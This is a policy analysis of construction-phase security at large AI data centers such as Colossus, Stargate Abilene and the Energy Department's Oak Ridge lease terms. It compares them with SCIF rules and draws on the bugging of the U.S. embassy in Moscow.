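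In 2025, Meta started putting AI servers in large weatherproof tents, with factory-made power and cooling equipment, to add computing capacity sooner than its permanent halls would allow. A tent wall won't resist forced entry as the steel mesh in a SCIF's Wall B does, so almost all the protection has to come from guards, alarms and the surrounding campus. But a tent has few closed cavities where someone could hide a device. Its weak points during construction are more likely to be the power and cooling modules, which arrive already assembled.

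### The SCIF sequence, item by item

The table below compares the Memphis-area sites and Abilene with the main steps of a domestic SCIF project. "Publicly documented" means that there is evidence of the practice, and "publicly contradicted" means that there is evidence against it. "Not disclosed" means that the construction histories above do not show whether the practice was followed, though a job notice, a subcontract or a company's security page could still show this.

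| Step in a SCIF project | Colossus and Colossus II | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Approved security plan before contract award | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Final design approved before construction | Not disclosed | Publicly contradicted |
| US companies among the main builders | Publicly documented | Publicly documented |
| Crew limited to U.S. persons | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
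| Controlled access to the site | Publicly documented | Not disclosed |
| Restricted drawings | Not disclosed | Publicly contradicted |
| Control of materials | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Independent security inspection | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Building quickly doesn't prove that xAI or Crusoe lacked a security plan. A competent team could write one in a week or two, and the SCIF rules set no minimum time. Getting independent approval before the contractors sign is harder, because neither company has an obvious government sponsor to approve a plan for a commercial server hall.

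Crusoe added six buildings and a power plant at Abilene after breaking ground, so no one could have approved the whole design in advance. An accrediting official might have treated each building as a separate project, and later approvals could have been quick because the buildings repeat one design. The campus as Crusoe built it conflicts with advance approval, but a phased version might have passed.

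Another problem at Colossus is that one of its main users arrived after the building was finished. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing there, with capacity building up from May 2026 and the deal running to May 2029, according to SpaceWar. Anthropic can ask for better locks, inspect the halls, and question SpaceX about its contractors, but it can no longer observe the work they did in 2024 before closing the walls. Renting finished capacity is common in the industry, so other tenants will have the same problem wherever the first owner keeps poor construction records.

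**Builders.** Darana Hybrid is based in Ohio, and the lead contractors at Abilene are established American firms, so in their choice of lead builders both projects look much like a domestic SCIF job. That doesn't establish who owns the 90 or so subcontractors at Abilene or whether their workers are U.S. persons. Every U.S. employer has to check that a new hire may legally work, but people on many temporary visas pass that check without being U.S. persons. Neither project is known to have had a rule excluding them.

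Screening workers is harder here than it would be for an ordinary SCIF because there are 90 subcontractors, some with smaller firms and agencies under them, and the site manager depends on dozens of personnel offices to check documents honestly. But supervision was fairly dense. Rosendin had committed 180 supervisors, and Southland Brandt expected to have about 200 field supervisors for a workforce of 900 or more. Their job was to manage quality and safety, but they would also have a good chance of noticing a stranger in the crew.

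**Site access.** The Daily Memphian describes "tight security and surveillance" around xAI's complex on both sides of the state line, and reports that an employee told a television reporter not to film. The complex was growing rapidly at the time, so at least some of that security surrounded active construction. The security doesn't show that xAI was looking for foreign agents, since local opposition, theft and the price of the chips could each explain it.

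xAI was more relaxed with a visitor it had chosen. Soon after the first cluster came online it let a technology reviewer bring cameras into the halls for Kennedy, in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, a tour sponsored by the server maker Supermicro and released as a public video. A supervised visit isn't a failure of site control. Yet an agency that avoids publishing even a SCIF's address would hardly let a supplier advertise with footage of the interior, so xAI seems to have seen the layout of its racks as publicity more than as a secret.

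Public filings cited by Construction Equipment Guide list a guard house at Abilene. The filings don't show when it opened or what its guards looked for. A permanent guard house at the gate of a finished campus is part of the campus's security once it is operating.

The evidence from Abilene is firmest on drawings. Epoch AI's sources include an air-pollution permit application with blueprints of the first two buildings. State filings give floor areas, costs and expected completion dates, including the date the first building's interior work was due to end. ENR reported that each building has four halls around a central utility hall, with 500 racks and up to 25 megawatts in each of the four. Rosendin's superintendent and DPR's managers said the repetition was deliberate, because a crew that has built one hall can build the next one faster.

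None of this would help much with stealing model weights. It might help a saboteur, because it shows that one central space serves all four halls. The detailed electrical and controls drawings matter more, and there is no sign that Crusoe published them, but they must have circulated widely within the project. When the team had to swap some equipment, Rosendin's superintendent had 84 people from the office working on changes to keep the job on schedule, and the group cut a possible delay of 154 days to 28. Builders in a hurry tend to share drawings before sorting out permissions. A SCIF project could also give 84 people access, but it would have to list them by name and control the copies.

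**Materials.** Prefabrication moves much of the construction away from the site. At Abilene, the team used factory-made panels, equipment skids and racks that combined several trades' work, and Rosendin standardized even its underground conduits. A worker in a distant workshop can tamper with a module where no guard at Abilene would see it, but a few workshops are easier to supervise than a site with thousands of people. An inspector who knows the standard module also has a better chance of spotting one that differs. DPR's own crews made its panels, so a chain of custody for them would have been fairly easy to set up.

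Domestic SCIF rules don't normally require special control of materials either, so a blank entry in this row wouldn't distinguish a data center from many accredited rooms. Lawyers who advise developers are at least familiar with the practice. *Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, recommends tracing the equipment for power, cooling, controls, security and networks to the countries where it was designed, made and programmed, and writing security duties into contracts. The firm was still recommending this in October 2026, which suggests that some clients had not done it, although law firms also send alerts about things careful clients already do.

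**Inspection.** Both projects have had outside inspectors for ordinary purposes. Mississippi's staff could note missing protection around storm drains at Southaven because state law gave them access and a standard to check against. A security inspector would need both too, but no equivalent law provides for security inspections of commercial data centers. An inspection would happen only if an owner, tenant, lender or insurer asked for it, and they would have little reason to publish the result.

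Neither Colossus nor Abilene shows any sign of formal accreditation or private certification, the two highest of the four grades of adoption. Whether each site is graded "selected measures" or "none" depends on precautions that a visitor might not notice.

### What silence can show

Data center companies tend to keep quiet whether or not they have something to hide. *Data centers are being built across Texas every day* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) describes how reporters from an Austin radio station asked to tour several data centers in three counties. Most of the companies declined or never replied, and the reporters went to a university computing center instead. Companies with excellent security and companies with poor security would both refuse such a request, so outsiders can learn almost nothing about a company's security from its refusal.

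The public record also covers some practices better than others. Blueprints become public because environmental law requires permit applications, and contractors' names become public when unpaid firms file liens. Companies selling shares publish construction times that make them look good. No comparable process reveals background checks, gate searches or sealed shipments. It's therefore unsurprising that the contradictions in the table concern drawings and the order of work, which companies document in the ordinary course of business.

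A lack of public evidence would be more informative about measures that a company can't keep secret. A company can hide its camera positions, but it can't limit a 5,000-person site to U.S. persons without telling its subcontractors, who would have to tell applicants. Job notices and union referral forms would therefore be a better test of this restriction than the companies' own statements. If a thorough search of them found no such condition, that would be moderately good evidence that the site didn't have one. The search would not show whether anyone inspects the transformers.

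Explaining why the electrical design at Abilene left out spare circuits, Rosendin's superintendent told ENR that the team followed the building code and industry standards "and moved forward." This is only a small hint about priorities, since the remark was about cables rather than security. SpaceX similarly describes a company-wide method, "The Algorithm", that begins with questioning requirements and deleting unnecessary steps. People who work this way would probably demand a good reason for each item in a construction security plan. Checking a shipment of controllers is easier to justify than an approval that holds up the whole contract.

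### Counterintelligence hiring

AI companies are spending more on protection from spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia hired 16. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

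At those rates, the 55 people whom Anthropic and OpenAI hired in 2026 cost roughly $11 million to $28 million a year in pay. That is a lot for a security department but little next to the Abilene campus, whose capital cost Epoch AI puts at $31.2 billion. The new staff could still have a large effect if they had authority over builders and suppliers, but the figures contain no evidence that they do. The cases behind the hiring boom involve people and offices: an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a conference room, and the relationship between Nvidia's former chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent. The advertised jobs are for investigators and threat analysts.

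The timing of the hiring is another reason not to treat it as evidence about construction. xAI converted the Colossus factory in 2024, and by July 2026 all eight buildings at Abilene had their structures and roofs. An investigator who joined OpenAI this year arrived after most of the walls had been closed. OpenAI also doesn't own the campus, so its staff would need rights under the lease to question Crusoe's subcontractors. The new hires are more likely to influence sites still being planned, such as the later Stargate campuses, where OpenAI can raise the matter before anyone signs a contract.

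### Commercial clouds for classified work

Some companies in the industry already build for classified customers. Amazon opened a cloud region (a group of data centers run as a single service) for Top Secret work in 2014, after winning a CIA contract. Microsoft made its own Top Secret cloud generally available in 2021, and in 2024 Google gained authorization to host Top Secret data on an isolated version of its cloud. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, also runs classified regions for the US government. These systems have no connection to the public internet.

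Where such a region holds sensitive compartmented information, the space has to be an accredited SCIF. Amazon and the others must therefore have found sponsors, satisfied accrediting officials and passed inspections for rooms full of servers, so the rules can work for data centers as well as small conference rooms. Secrecy rules also leave room for commercial AI. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a Top Secret cloud in 2024, so the weights of what was then a leading commercial model have already run in space that meets the government's standards.

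SpaceX, which now owns Colossus, is a similar case outside the cloud business. It launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions in 2025, and its Starshield satellite network serves government customers. Such work normally involves classified information, so SpaceX almost certainly has accredited rooms, cleared staff and managers familiar with construction security plans. xAI finished the first Colossus before SpaceX bought it, but the Southaven expansion has continued under SpaceX.

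These companies' government customers make accreditation a condition of the contract, but no customer does so at Colossus or Abilene. An intelligence agency pays for the extra work and refuses to move its data in until the accrediting official has signed. A commercial tenant could set similar conditions through a private certifier, but rivals would be offering to take the same building without those conditions.

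The classified regions are less useful for judging speed and size. Their locations and layouts are secret, so outsiders can't check how long they took to build, how much power they draw, or whether the providers built new halls or converted existing ones. Amazon's latest government expansion may offer a clearer comparison. In November 2025, the company announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and high-performance computing for federal agencies, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and unclassified government regions, with construction starting in 2026. Amazon hasn't broken down that capacity by classification level. If the Top Secret share is large, its builders will have to apply the SCIF rules at a scale approaching Abilene's.

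## What federal-land sites require of developers

Amazon follows the SCIF rules in its classified regions because government customers won't use those regions otherwise. When a developer builds an AI data center on federal land, the government is its landlord, not its customer. No agency is planning to put secret data there, so no accrediting official has to approve the building, but the government can still attach conditions to the lease. In 2025, two presidents issued orders about offering federal land for AI data centers, and only the first order specified what the security conditions should be.

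### From Order 14141 to Order 14318

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025. It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The target was to start construction by January 1, 2026, and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

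The order addressed security at each stage. Bidders would submit a site security plan, including rules on which people and materials could enter, and officials would weigh those plans when choosing the winners. The leases would then require the companies to meet standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, and the order named AI model weights among the things to protect. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute would choose the standards after consulting several officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, whose office issues ICD 705. Companies would also have to report who was investing in the project and keep out anyone the two departments considered a security risk. Within a year, the Defense Department was to issue regulations protecting the computing hardware, with penalties for violations.

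Fewer of these requirements would have applied to construction than the list suggests. Order 14141 asked for plans to protect data centers in operation. The supply-chain standards might have covered a transformer before installation, and the two departments' power to exclude people and investors extended to construction. But the order didn't set a general test for construction workers, such as citizenship or a background check, or call for wall inspections. It also let the two departments omit lease terms that they thought didn't serve national security or the public interest. Most of the order's effect depended on standards that NIST hadn't yet chosen. The intelligence director could have suggested borrowing from the SCIF rules, but the order didn't require this.

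The order had been in force for 190 days when President Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, almost six months before the hardware regulations were due. The revocation is a single sentence in Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order is mainly about speed. It shortens environmental reviews for large data centers and for the factories and power plants that supply them, and it directs agencies to find financial support for them. It contains nothing about model weights or supply-chain security. Its list of "covered components" includes transformers, switchgear and network switches, much the same items a saboteur might tamper with, but listing them only helps projects get permits faster.

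Order 14318 mentions national security, for example by requiring financial support to be consistent with it and by making leases on military bases subject to "security and force protection considerations". But none of these provisions sets requirements for developers, so the order dropped the earlier order's security terms rather than weakening them. It didn't forbid such terms, and an agency that leases out land can still write its own, as the Energy Department did within a few months.

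### The Energy Department's terms at Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy (DOE) identified 16 possible sites in April 2025. The day after Trump signed the new order, the department chose four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and the Paducah site in Kentucky. All four have a history of nuclear work, according to *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a guide for bidders from the law firm Perkins Coie.

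The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) sets the conditions for Oak Ridge and offers about 245 acres in two areas. Site Area A is next to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Site Area B is where the K-25 plant enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project. Neither area has security protocols or access restrictions of its own. Area A is outside the laboratory's fence, and a state highway runs through it. Area B shares its roads with neighboring owners and borders a museum with daily visitors.

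More than half of Area B is now a national historical park, where preservation agreements restrict development. If the parties change those agreements, DOE presumes that a data center there would have to show people on a public viewing platform how big the old plant was, and so be "constructed to draw attention". The platform would also give anyone on it a clear view of the construction work. SCIF designers, by contrast, avoid revealing that a room exists at a particular address.

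The strictest terms cover ownership and foreign ties. A bidder must be a US-registered entity with majority US ownership and control and a physical place of business in the country. It must certify that no participant is an "entity of concern", which includes companies on several US government lists, including a list of Chinese military companies. The bidder and each participant must file separate disclosures of their foreign connections and update them within 15 business days of learning about a change. DOE reviews the project for foreign influence before selection and throughout the lease. It can remove a company or an individual from the project or end the lease, and nobody can appeal the result of a review.

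No outside authority is known to have had that power over the contractors at Colossus or Abilene. How effective the power would be depends on which companies count as participants. If DOE looks only at those named in the proposal, it will miss most of the subcontractors on a project like Abilene, which had about 90 of them.

The bidding terms don't require construction workers to be U.S. persons, and they don't mention clearances or background checks. A clause that DOE may add to the lease requires the developer to report the citizenship of new board members. SCIF builders, by contrast, have to know whether workers such as electricians are U.S. persons. DOE could later add a similar rule, because construction on the site is subject to its security requirements, but bidders can't tell from the request what those will be.

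Every bidder must propose a security plan covering cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks. DOE expects to refine the plan with the selected developer, based on "existing standards" that the request doesn't specify. DOE can demand changes to the plan at any time during the lease.

This is the closest thing in the program to a construction security plan. A government office reviews it, and the first version exists before anyone signs the lease. But the request doesn't require a site security manager, and it doesn't make the developer wait for DOE's approval before awarding the construction contract, which is what makes the SCIF version effective. DOE reserves the right to enter the property at reasonable times, so it could inspect the inside of the walls before the crew closes them, but it has not committed to using that right. No official is known to have had the same right for security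 purposes at Colossus or Abilene.

**Equipment.** Bidders have to say which resources and materials will come from abroad. Under the possible lease clauses, the developer would also have to notify DOE before changing its equipment plans to include drones made in a "foreign country of concern", equipment with source code written there, or internet-connected equipment from there. It would also have to give advance notice if a change would give a company from such a country physical or remote access to equipment after delivery.

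These clauses target the remote maintenance connections that many manufacturers keep. They are stricter than the ordinary rules for a SCIF inside the United States, where a builder can usually buy from any supplier. They wouldn't cover a listening device inside an ordinary cable, because a cable has no source code and doesn't go online by itself. Developers must notify DOE but don't need its permission, although DOE can respond by demanding safeguards or ending the lease.

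The developer can't sublease or transfer the site without DOE's written approval. The government could therefore examine a tenant that arrived after construction, as Anthropic did at Colossus. The tenant would still have to assess for itself how well the builders had protected the site.

The developer pays for nearly everything, including utilities, site preparation, a DOE-approved fence, and removal of the buildings at the end of the lease. The project must be viable without government money, although the developer can apply for a DOE loan.

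The scoring gives bidders little reason to spend more on security than they must. DOE gives the most weight to the bidder's finances and to what the government will receive for the land. The project plan is one of the two least important factors, and the security plan is one of 17 items within it. DOE also considers a bidder's willingness to meet security requirements when it judges experience, and it can reject anyone who presents an unacceptable risk. But a bidder with excellent security would probably still lose to one with adequate security that offers more rent.

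| Subject | Order 14141 | Order 14318 | Oak Ridge bidding terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security plan from bidders | Required | Not mentioned | Required |
| Security standards | NIST to choose | Not mentioned | "Existing standards", unnamed |
| Model weights | Protected by name | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Supply chain | Must meet standards | Not mentioned | Covered in the security plan, with possible notice of some foreign equipment |
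| Foreign investors and owners | Reporting and exclusion | Not mentioned | Majority US ownership, disclosure and exclusion |
| Computing hardware | Regulations due in January 2026 | Not mentioned | No separate rules |
| Citizenship of builders | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

DOE restored much of what Trump had revoked, and it was more specific than Biden's order about foreign ownership. It didn't restore the two provisions that would matter most to a laboratory worried about theft, which were the explicit protection for model weights and the requirement to follow standards chosen by a public body.

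### Idaho, Savannah River and Paducah

The other three solicitations probably contain similar terms. Perkins Coie quotes a statement of purpose that DOE used in every solicitation, and describes all four sites as leased "as is, where is", with the developer responsible for building, running and eventually removing the project. DOE may well have reused its security clauses too. Savannah River is the most likely exception, because it belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and that agency has more to protect.

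The sites differ greatly in size. Idaho offered 44,000 acres, Paducah offered about 785, and Savannah River planned to lease between 250 and 450 acres out of more than 3,100. The developer pays at these sites as well. *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah* (Nuclear News, 2025) describes leases that applicants would fund entirely. At Idaho, applicants bear the costs from design to decommissioning, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025).

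McDonald and colleagues, who are lawyers, and the law firm Perkins Coie each wrote a guide for potential bidders. Both guides cover electricity, loans and deadlines, and Perkins Coie's main concerns were environmental permits and grid connections. Neither guide warns clients about vetting construction workers. That omission is only weak evidence that the leases don't require vetting, since short client alerts leave a lot out. Still, a lawyer would have good reason to mention a rule limiting thousands of workers to U.S. persons, because it would greatly affect hiring and costs.

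On July 20, 2026, NNSA (2026) selected Amentum, an engineering company that does much of its work for the US government, to negotiate a lease in phases at Savannah River. The plan is for a one-gigawatt data center with about two gigawatts of its own power, first from natural gas and later from nuclear reactors. The selection was not a final award, and any lease still depended on negotiations, permits, and safety and security evaluations.

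The outcome at the other three sites is less clear. DOE had planned to announce its choice for Idaho by December 19, 2025, and wanted to finish negotiating at Oak Ridge within 90 days of the December 1 deadline. At either site, the slower part of the process would have come after selection. At Oak Ridge, DOE can sign a conditional lease before it completes the environmental review, but the developer typically can't start construction until the review is done.

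Building on federal land is slow by this industry's standards. NNSA took 293 days to go from requesting proposals to selecting a company to negotiate with, while xAI says it built Colossus in 122 days. DOE expected a data center to need another six to 18 months of development and then one or two years of construction. If Amentum signed at the end of 2026 and kept to those times, the Savannah River data center would open between mid-2028 and mid-2030, later than the end-of-2027 target in Biden's order.

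Permits and lease talks already hold up construction on federal land, so waiting for approval of a construction security plan adds less delay than it would on a commercial project. If a DOE security office started early, it could review the plan during that time without delaying the project further. Given its customers, Amentum almost certainly employs people who have worked under such plans.

### Leases on military bases

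The Air Force and the Army can lease their currently unneeded land to private companies. Order 14318 directs the Defense Department to find suitable sites on its bases and lease them competitively for data centers and related projects. The department decides when this is necessary or desirable, and the leases are meant to support its energy, workforce and mission needs.

The order's only security condition covers security and force protection, the military's term for protecting its own people, equipment and facilities from attack. A base commander could satisfy it by keeping the construction crew away from the runway and the ammunition. The order would also support a commander who insisted on background checks for every worker and inspections of every delivery, but it doesn't require either. The protection on a military site therefore depends on the lease and on how much the commander cares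 about the tenant's model weights.

A military base already controls who enters, which gives it one practical advantage over Oak Ridge if the leased parcel is inside the gates. But both the developer and the base commander have reason to put a data center at the edge of the base with its own entrance. The developer doesn't want several thousand workers waiting at a military checkpoint every morning, and the commander doesn't want them driving past the barracks. A parcel with a separate gate might be outside the base's entry controls even though it is on base land.

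### Owned, guarded or accredited

Government ownership, guarding and accreditation are separate, and a site can have any one of them without the others. People who read about "AI data centers on federal land" may wrongly assume that the government will guard or certify them.

At Oak Ridge, the government owns both areas but leaves them open. The request describes a real estate transaction, not the purchase of a facility for DOE's own use. Ownership gives DOE considerable powers as a landlord, but it doesn't mean the sites will be guarded.

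A guarded site, such as a military base or the fenced part of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has a controlled perimeter and people who respond to alarms. Most buildings inside the perimeter are ordinary offices and workshops that are not accredited for the most closely held intelligence.

An accredited building has passed the whole SCIF process, or an equivalent process for another kind of classified information. It doesn't have to be on government land. Government contractors rent SCIF space in private buildings, which is why Holland & Knight wrote its alert about the SCIF rules for commercial landlords.

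Guarding can help with accreditation because a military base, or a compound with its own response force, can count as security in depth. If a developer on a base later found a government sponsor, the accrediting official could apply the lighter standards to part of the developer's building.

None of that vets the construction crew, who have permission to enter the leased land. A pass office may check a worker's identity and criminal record before issuing a badge, which is more than xAI is known to have done at Colossus. That check would catch someone using a false name or wanted by the police, but a foreign intelligence service would more likely recruit a worker with a clean record, or tamper with equipment at the factory and let an unwitting driver deliver it. To stop that, someone has to watch the work and inspect deliveries on the leased parcel itself. If a lease leaves those tasks to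 the developer, they are no more likely to be done on a base than in Abilene.

### Commercial AI beside nuclear work

The security case for federal sites rests mostly on DOE's powers as landlord to exclude a foreign-controlled supplier, enter the property, refuse a tenant and end the lease. A private landowner could write most of these powers into a contract but would lack the government's intelligence about which suppliers to worry about. The nuclear sites may also have armed guards nearby already, and DOE advertises local engineers and tradespeople who are used to demanding standards. A neighboring laboratory could become a customer. If it wanted to run classified work in part of the building, it could help provide the government sponsor for accreditation that commercial server halls lack.

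Locating a data center next to a nuclear site also creates risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, examines AI companies' increasingly close work with DOE's laboratories. The most secret weapons systems run on networks that don't connect to the outside, but much of the research computing around them is more open, and the companies often work there. Wentz worries that hackers who break in to steal commercial AI secrets could also learn something about nuclear work.

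The US government might also misread the intrusion. Officials who find a foreign hacker in systems connected to nuclear work can't easily tell whether the hacker wanted model weights or was scouting for an attack on the nuclear arsenal. They might retaliate much more strongly than they would over a theft from an ordinary company. Wentz sees some benefit in this, because the danger may deter a rival state. But if it doesn't, the resulting crisis could be worse.

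Attackers also look for the partner with the weakest security. Wentz gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. If a well-defended laboratory shares data with less careful companies, such a group could get the data from those companies instead.

The CSIS analysis concerns shared data and networks, not land, so it applies only partly to the leased sites. A company that leases land from DOE but connects nothing to the laboratory adds little to the risk CSIS describes. Oak Ridge's Area A may not stay that separate, because DOE wants bidders there to explain how being close to the laboratory would help them innovate, and it hopes the site can support the laboratory's own computing from as early as October 2028. Any data link the developer and the laboratory build for this purpose would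 be a worthwhile target for attackers.

A big construction project would give thousands of people an ordinary reason to spend a year or two next to a nuclear laboratory or weapons site. A spy among them could target the data center, the neighboring site or both. DOE's Oak Ridge terms ban any structure or activity that harms site security, and some land and patrol roads bordering Area A are already off limits. These measures protect the laboratory from the data center and its builders, but they don't protect the data center from a spy on the construction crew.

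DOE's powers as landlord look more valuable than the location. DOE would have the same rights to inspect and exclude on empty federal land with no laboratory nearby, where a break-in could not be mistaken for an attack on nuclear systems. Developers would mainly lose the existing guards, and at Oak Ridge the leased parcels are outside the laboratory's fence anyway. Access to electricity gives developers a different reason to prefer the nuclear sites. Perkins Coie emphasizes transmission lines, water and room for new reactors when it compares the four.

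Commercial AI can also run on a nuclear site without new construction. Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its own Venado supercomputer, in a building the laboratory controls. This works for using a model, but a supercomputer built for government research can't replace the campuses where companies train their largest models.

### How the programs grade

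None of the federal programs is known to have produced a finished building to inspect, so the four grades of adoption here measure what the programs' terms require.

| Program | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14141 | Selected measures, never carried out | Supply-chain standards and the power to exclude people and investors would have covered some of the construction phase |
| Order 14318 | None | No security requirement for builders or materials |
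| Oak Ridge | Selected measures | Screening for foreign ties and a security plan that covers the supply chain |
| Savannah River | Probably selected measures | Shared DOE approach, with security evaluations before any lease |
| Idaho and Paducah | Probably selected measures | Shared DOE approach |
| Air Force and Army leases | Depends on the lease | The order requires only that the military consider security |

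Oak Ridge is near the top of the "selected measures" grade. A government office reviews the developer's security plan and can end the lease if the developer doesn't deal with a serious risk. Sites in this grade usually have less outside control. Oak Ridge doesn't reach the next grade because nobody has to certify the construction, and the developer can hire its builders before DOE has settled the plan.

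Another lease condition, barring developers from signing construction contracts until DOE approves the security plan, would close much of that gap. DOE could add it at any site where it hasn't yet signed a lease, which included Savannah River in July 2026. Adding it after a developer has hired contractors would mean reopening their contracts and paying for the changes.

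## The argument for government-grade construction security

A lease condition like that is worth adding only if a foreign intelligence service would use the construction phase to get at an AI data center, and if the rules for classified buildings would get in its way. The argument that both are true has four premises:

1. Capable states will make frontier AI facilities a top target.
2. Construction gives those states a workable way in.
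3. An owner who leaves security out during construction can't add it in time.
4. The measures that protect classified facilities would stop enough of this to matter.

If all four hold, the builders of frontier AI data centers should follow those measures from the start. If spies have no interest in the building, or have much easier ways to reach what is inside it, securing its construction protects very little. Congress documented one bugged building in great detail, but there is very little public evidence about spies on AI construction sites.

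### Will states target the buildings?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI published in June 2024. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he notes that a trained model is only a large file. He argues that once models can do AI research, a country that steals the file gains automated researchers and can catch up almost at once. Aschenbrenner expected intelligence agencies to understand this within a few years and make AI their first priority, committing billions of dollars and thousands of employees and, in the extreme, launching commando raids.

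He wanted data centers with no outside network connection and with guards and fortifications like those of the most secure military bases. Protecting the weights would require new hardware and different cluster designs, so he thought companies had to start years before the threat was obvious. He was describing a future threat, and he conceded that stealing GPT-4's weights would not do much for China and that the Chinese government was probably not yet making its most extreme efforts.

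Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, make the fullest case for government-grade construction security. Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers, AI researchers and executives of companies that design and build data centers. In November 2024 they joined former special forces and intelligence professionals on a visit to a data center housing AI clusters for one of the largest cloud companies. On such tours, the former special forces operators ask who made the fire alarms and which company constructed the building.

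The visitors found uneven security. Taking photographs inside the data halls was hard, but something else, redacted in the published version, was easy. One operator described an attack on a key component that would cost less than $20,000. The site's security lead thought repairs would take six months to a year, partly because replacements for critical parts can take years to arrive. The Harrises put the facility's value at about $2 billion. They also found that data center companies take their security requirements mostly from customers' contracts rather than a common standard, so tenants who don't ask for security measures may not get any.

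Outsiders can't check much of this because the site, the component and the method are redacted, most of the interviewees are anonymous, and the detailed findings come from one visit. The $20,000 attack is good evidence that a data center makes a tempting target, but it is an attack on a finished building, so it isn't evidence about construction.

Even readers who accept this whole argument can object that states want what AI companies know, and that a sensible spy agency would target the companies' people before their buildings. Aschenbrenner himself thought training methods needed protection sooner than model weights, and that a spy could pick them up at parties in San Francisco. Researchers interviewed by Harris and Harris believed that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

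That objection is strong for theft but weak for sabotage, because anyone who wants to stop a training run has to reach the machines or something they depend on. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* says data centers could attract adversaries who simply want to harm a rival. WilmerHale says US data centers are attractive targets partly because they have control systems an attacker could manipulate, as well as sensitive data and export-controlled chips.

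The weights may also become more valuable during a building's lifetime. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is written mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. A campus designed now will still be running then. The premise is probably true of the largest campuses over their working lives, even if the staff are a better target today.

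### The US embassy in Moscow

The best evidence that a state can use construction to compromise a building comes from the U.S. embassy's office building in Moscow. The American and Soviet governments agreed in 1969 to exchange sites for new embassies, and in December 1972 they settled who would build them. Under the terms described in U.S. Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the host country would supply the materials for the foundation and frame and do that work itself. Its workers would also install most other systems, under the supervision of the embassy's owner and with materials the owner chose. Only the interior finishing of the top four floors was reserved entirely for the owner.

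Henry Hyde, then the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, later called the use of Soviet labor and materials a fatal error. *Introduction to ‘Embassy Moscow’* (Hyde, 1990) recounts the State Department's reasons for using them. If Americans built in Moscow, Soviet workers could claim the same right in Washington. Soviet labor might be cheaper, and the Soviets had built every other foreign embassy in the city. US intelligence agencies were confident that they could find and disable any devices.

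Construction of the new U.S. embassy in Moscow began in 1979. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987), Soviet factories cast concrete parts for the building off-site, without American supervision. Devices could therefore be hidden in the parts before delivery, and watching the crew assemble the frame would not have revealed them. Investigators eventually found surveillance equipment throughout the structure. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had planted it without access to the finishing work on the top floors, which the Americans had reserved for themselves.

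The Soviet government was building its own embassy in Washington with American workers, and the Senate committee compared the two sites. The last column of the table below adds the SCIF requirements for a new project in the United States.

| Matter | Soviet embassy site in Washington | US embassy site in Moscow | Domestic SCIF project today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | Vague room labels, and changes without warning during bidding | Nearly every office identified by name | The security plan sets the handling; DoD lets designers use vague labels |
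| Concrete | Poured on site only | Precast off site by the Soviets | No general ban on off-site work |
| Other materials | Full inspection before use, with frequent halts | Looser inspection, with the schedule first | Special procedures only if the accrediting official imposes them |
| Supervision | About 30 people watching 100 workers | 20 to 30 people watching 600 to 800 | A site security manager, but no required surveillance technicians |
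| Workers' movements | Strict badges and a fixed daily schedule | No effective system | Access control, in a form the plan chooses |
| Cameras and sensors | Inside and outside the buildings | Installed, but soon out of action after "mishaps" | Optional |

By these measures, the Soviet officials in Washington were stricter than the US government now requires its own builders to be on domestic projects. But the domestic rules do require a US company and a crew of US persons, which removes the worst feature of the Moscow site, a workforce controlled by a hostile government.

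Viktor Sheymov, a KGB defector, told the Americans in 1980 that the agency planned to fill the building with surveillance devices, and urged them to stop construction. A National Security Agency team found serious problems in 1982, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012). A Reuters clipping credits special imaging equipment with the first discoveries that year. Soviet crews nevertheless kept working until August 1985, when the building was about 65 percent complete.

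Hyde thought the delay probably occurred because diplomats wanted to avoid a quarrel and get their new offices, while intelligence officials still believed they could clean the building afterward. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also blamed the desire to finish the project. An AI developer with customers waiting would feel the same pressure, and would be unlikely to have a defector's warning to counter it.

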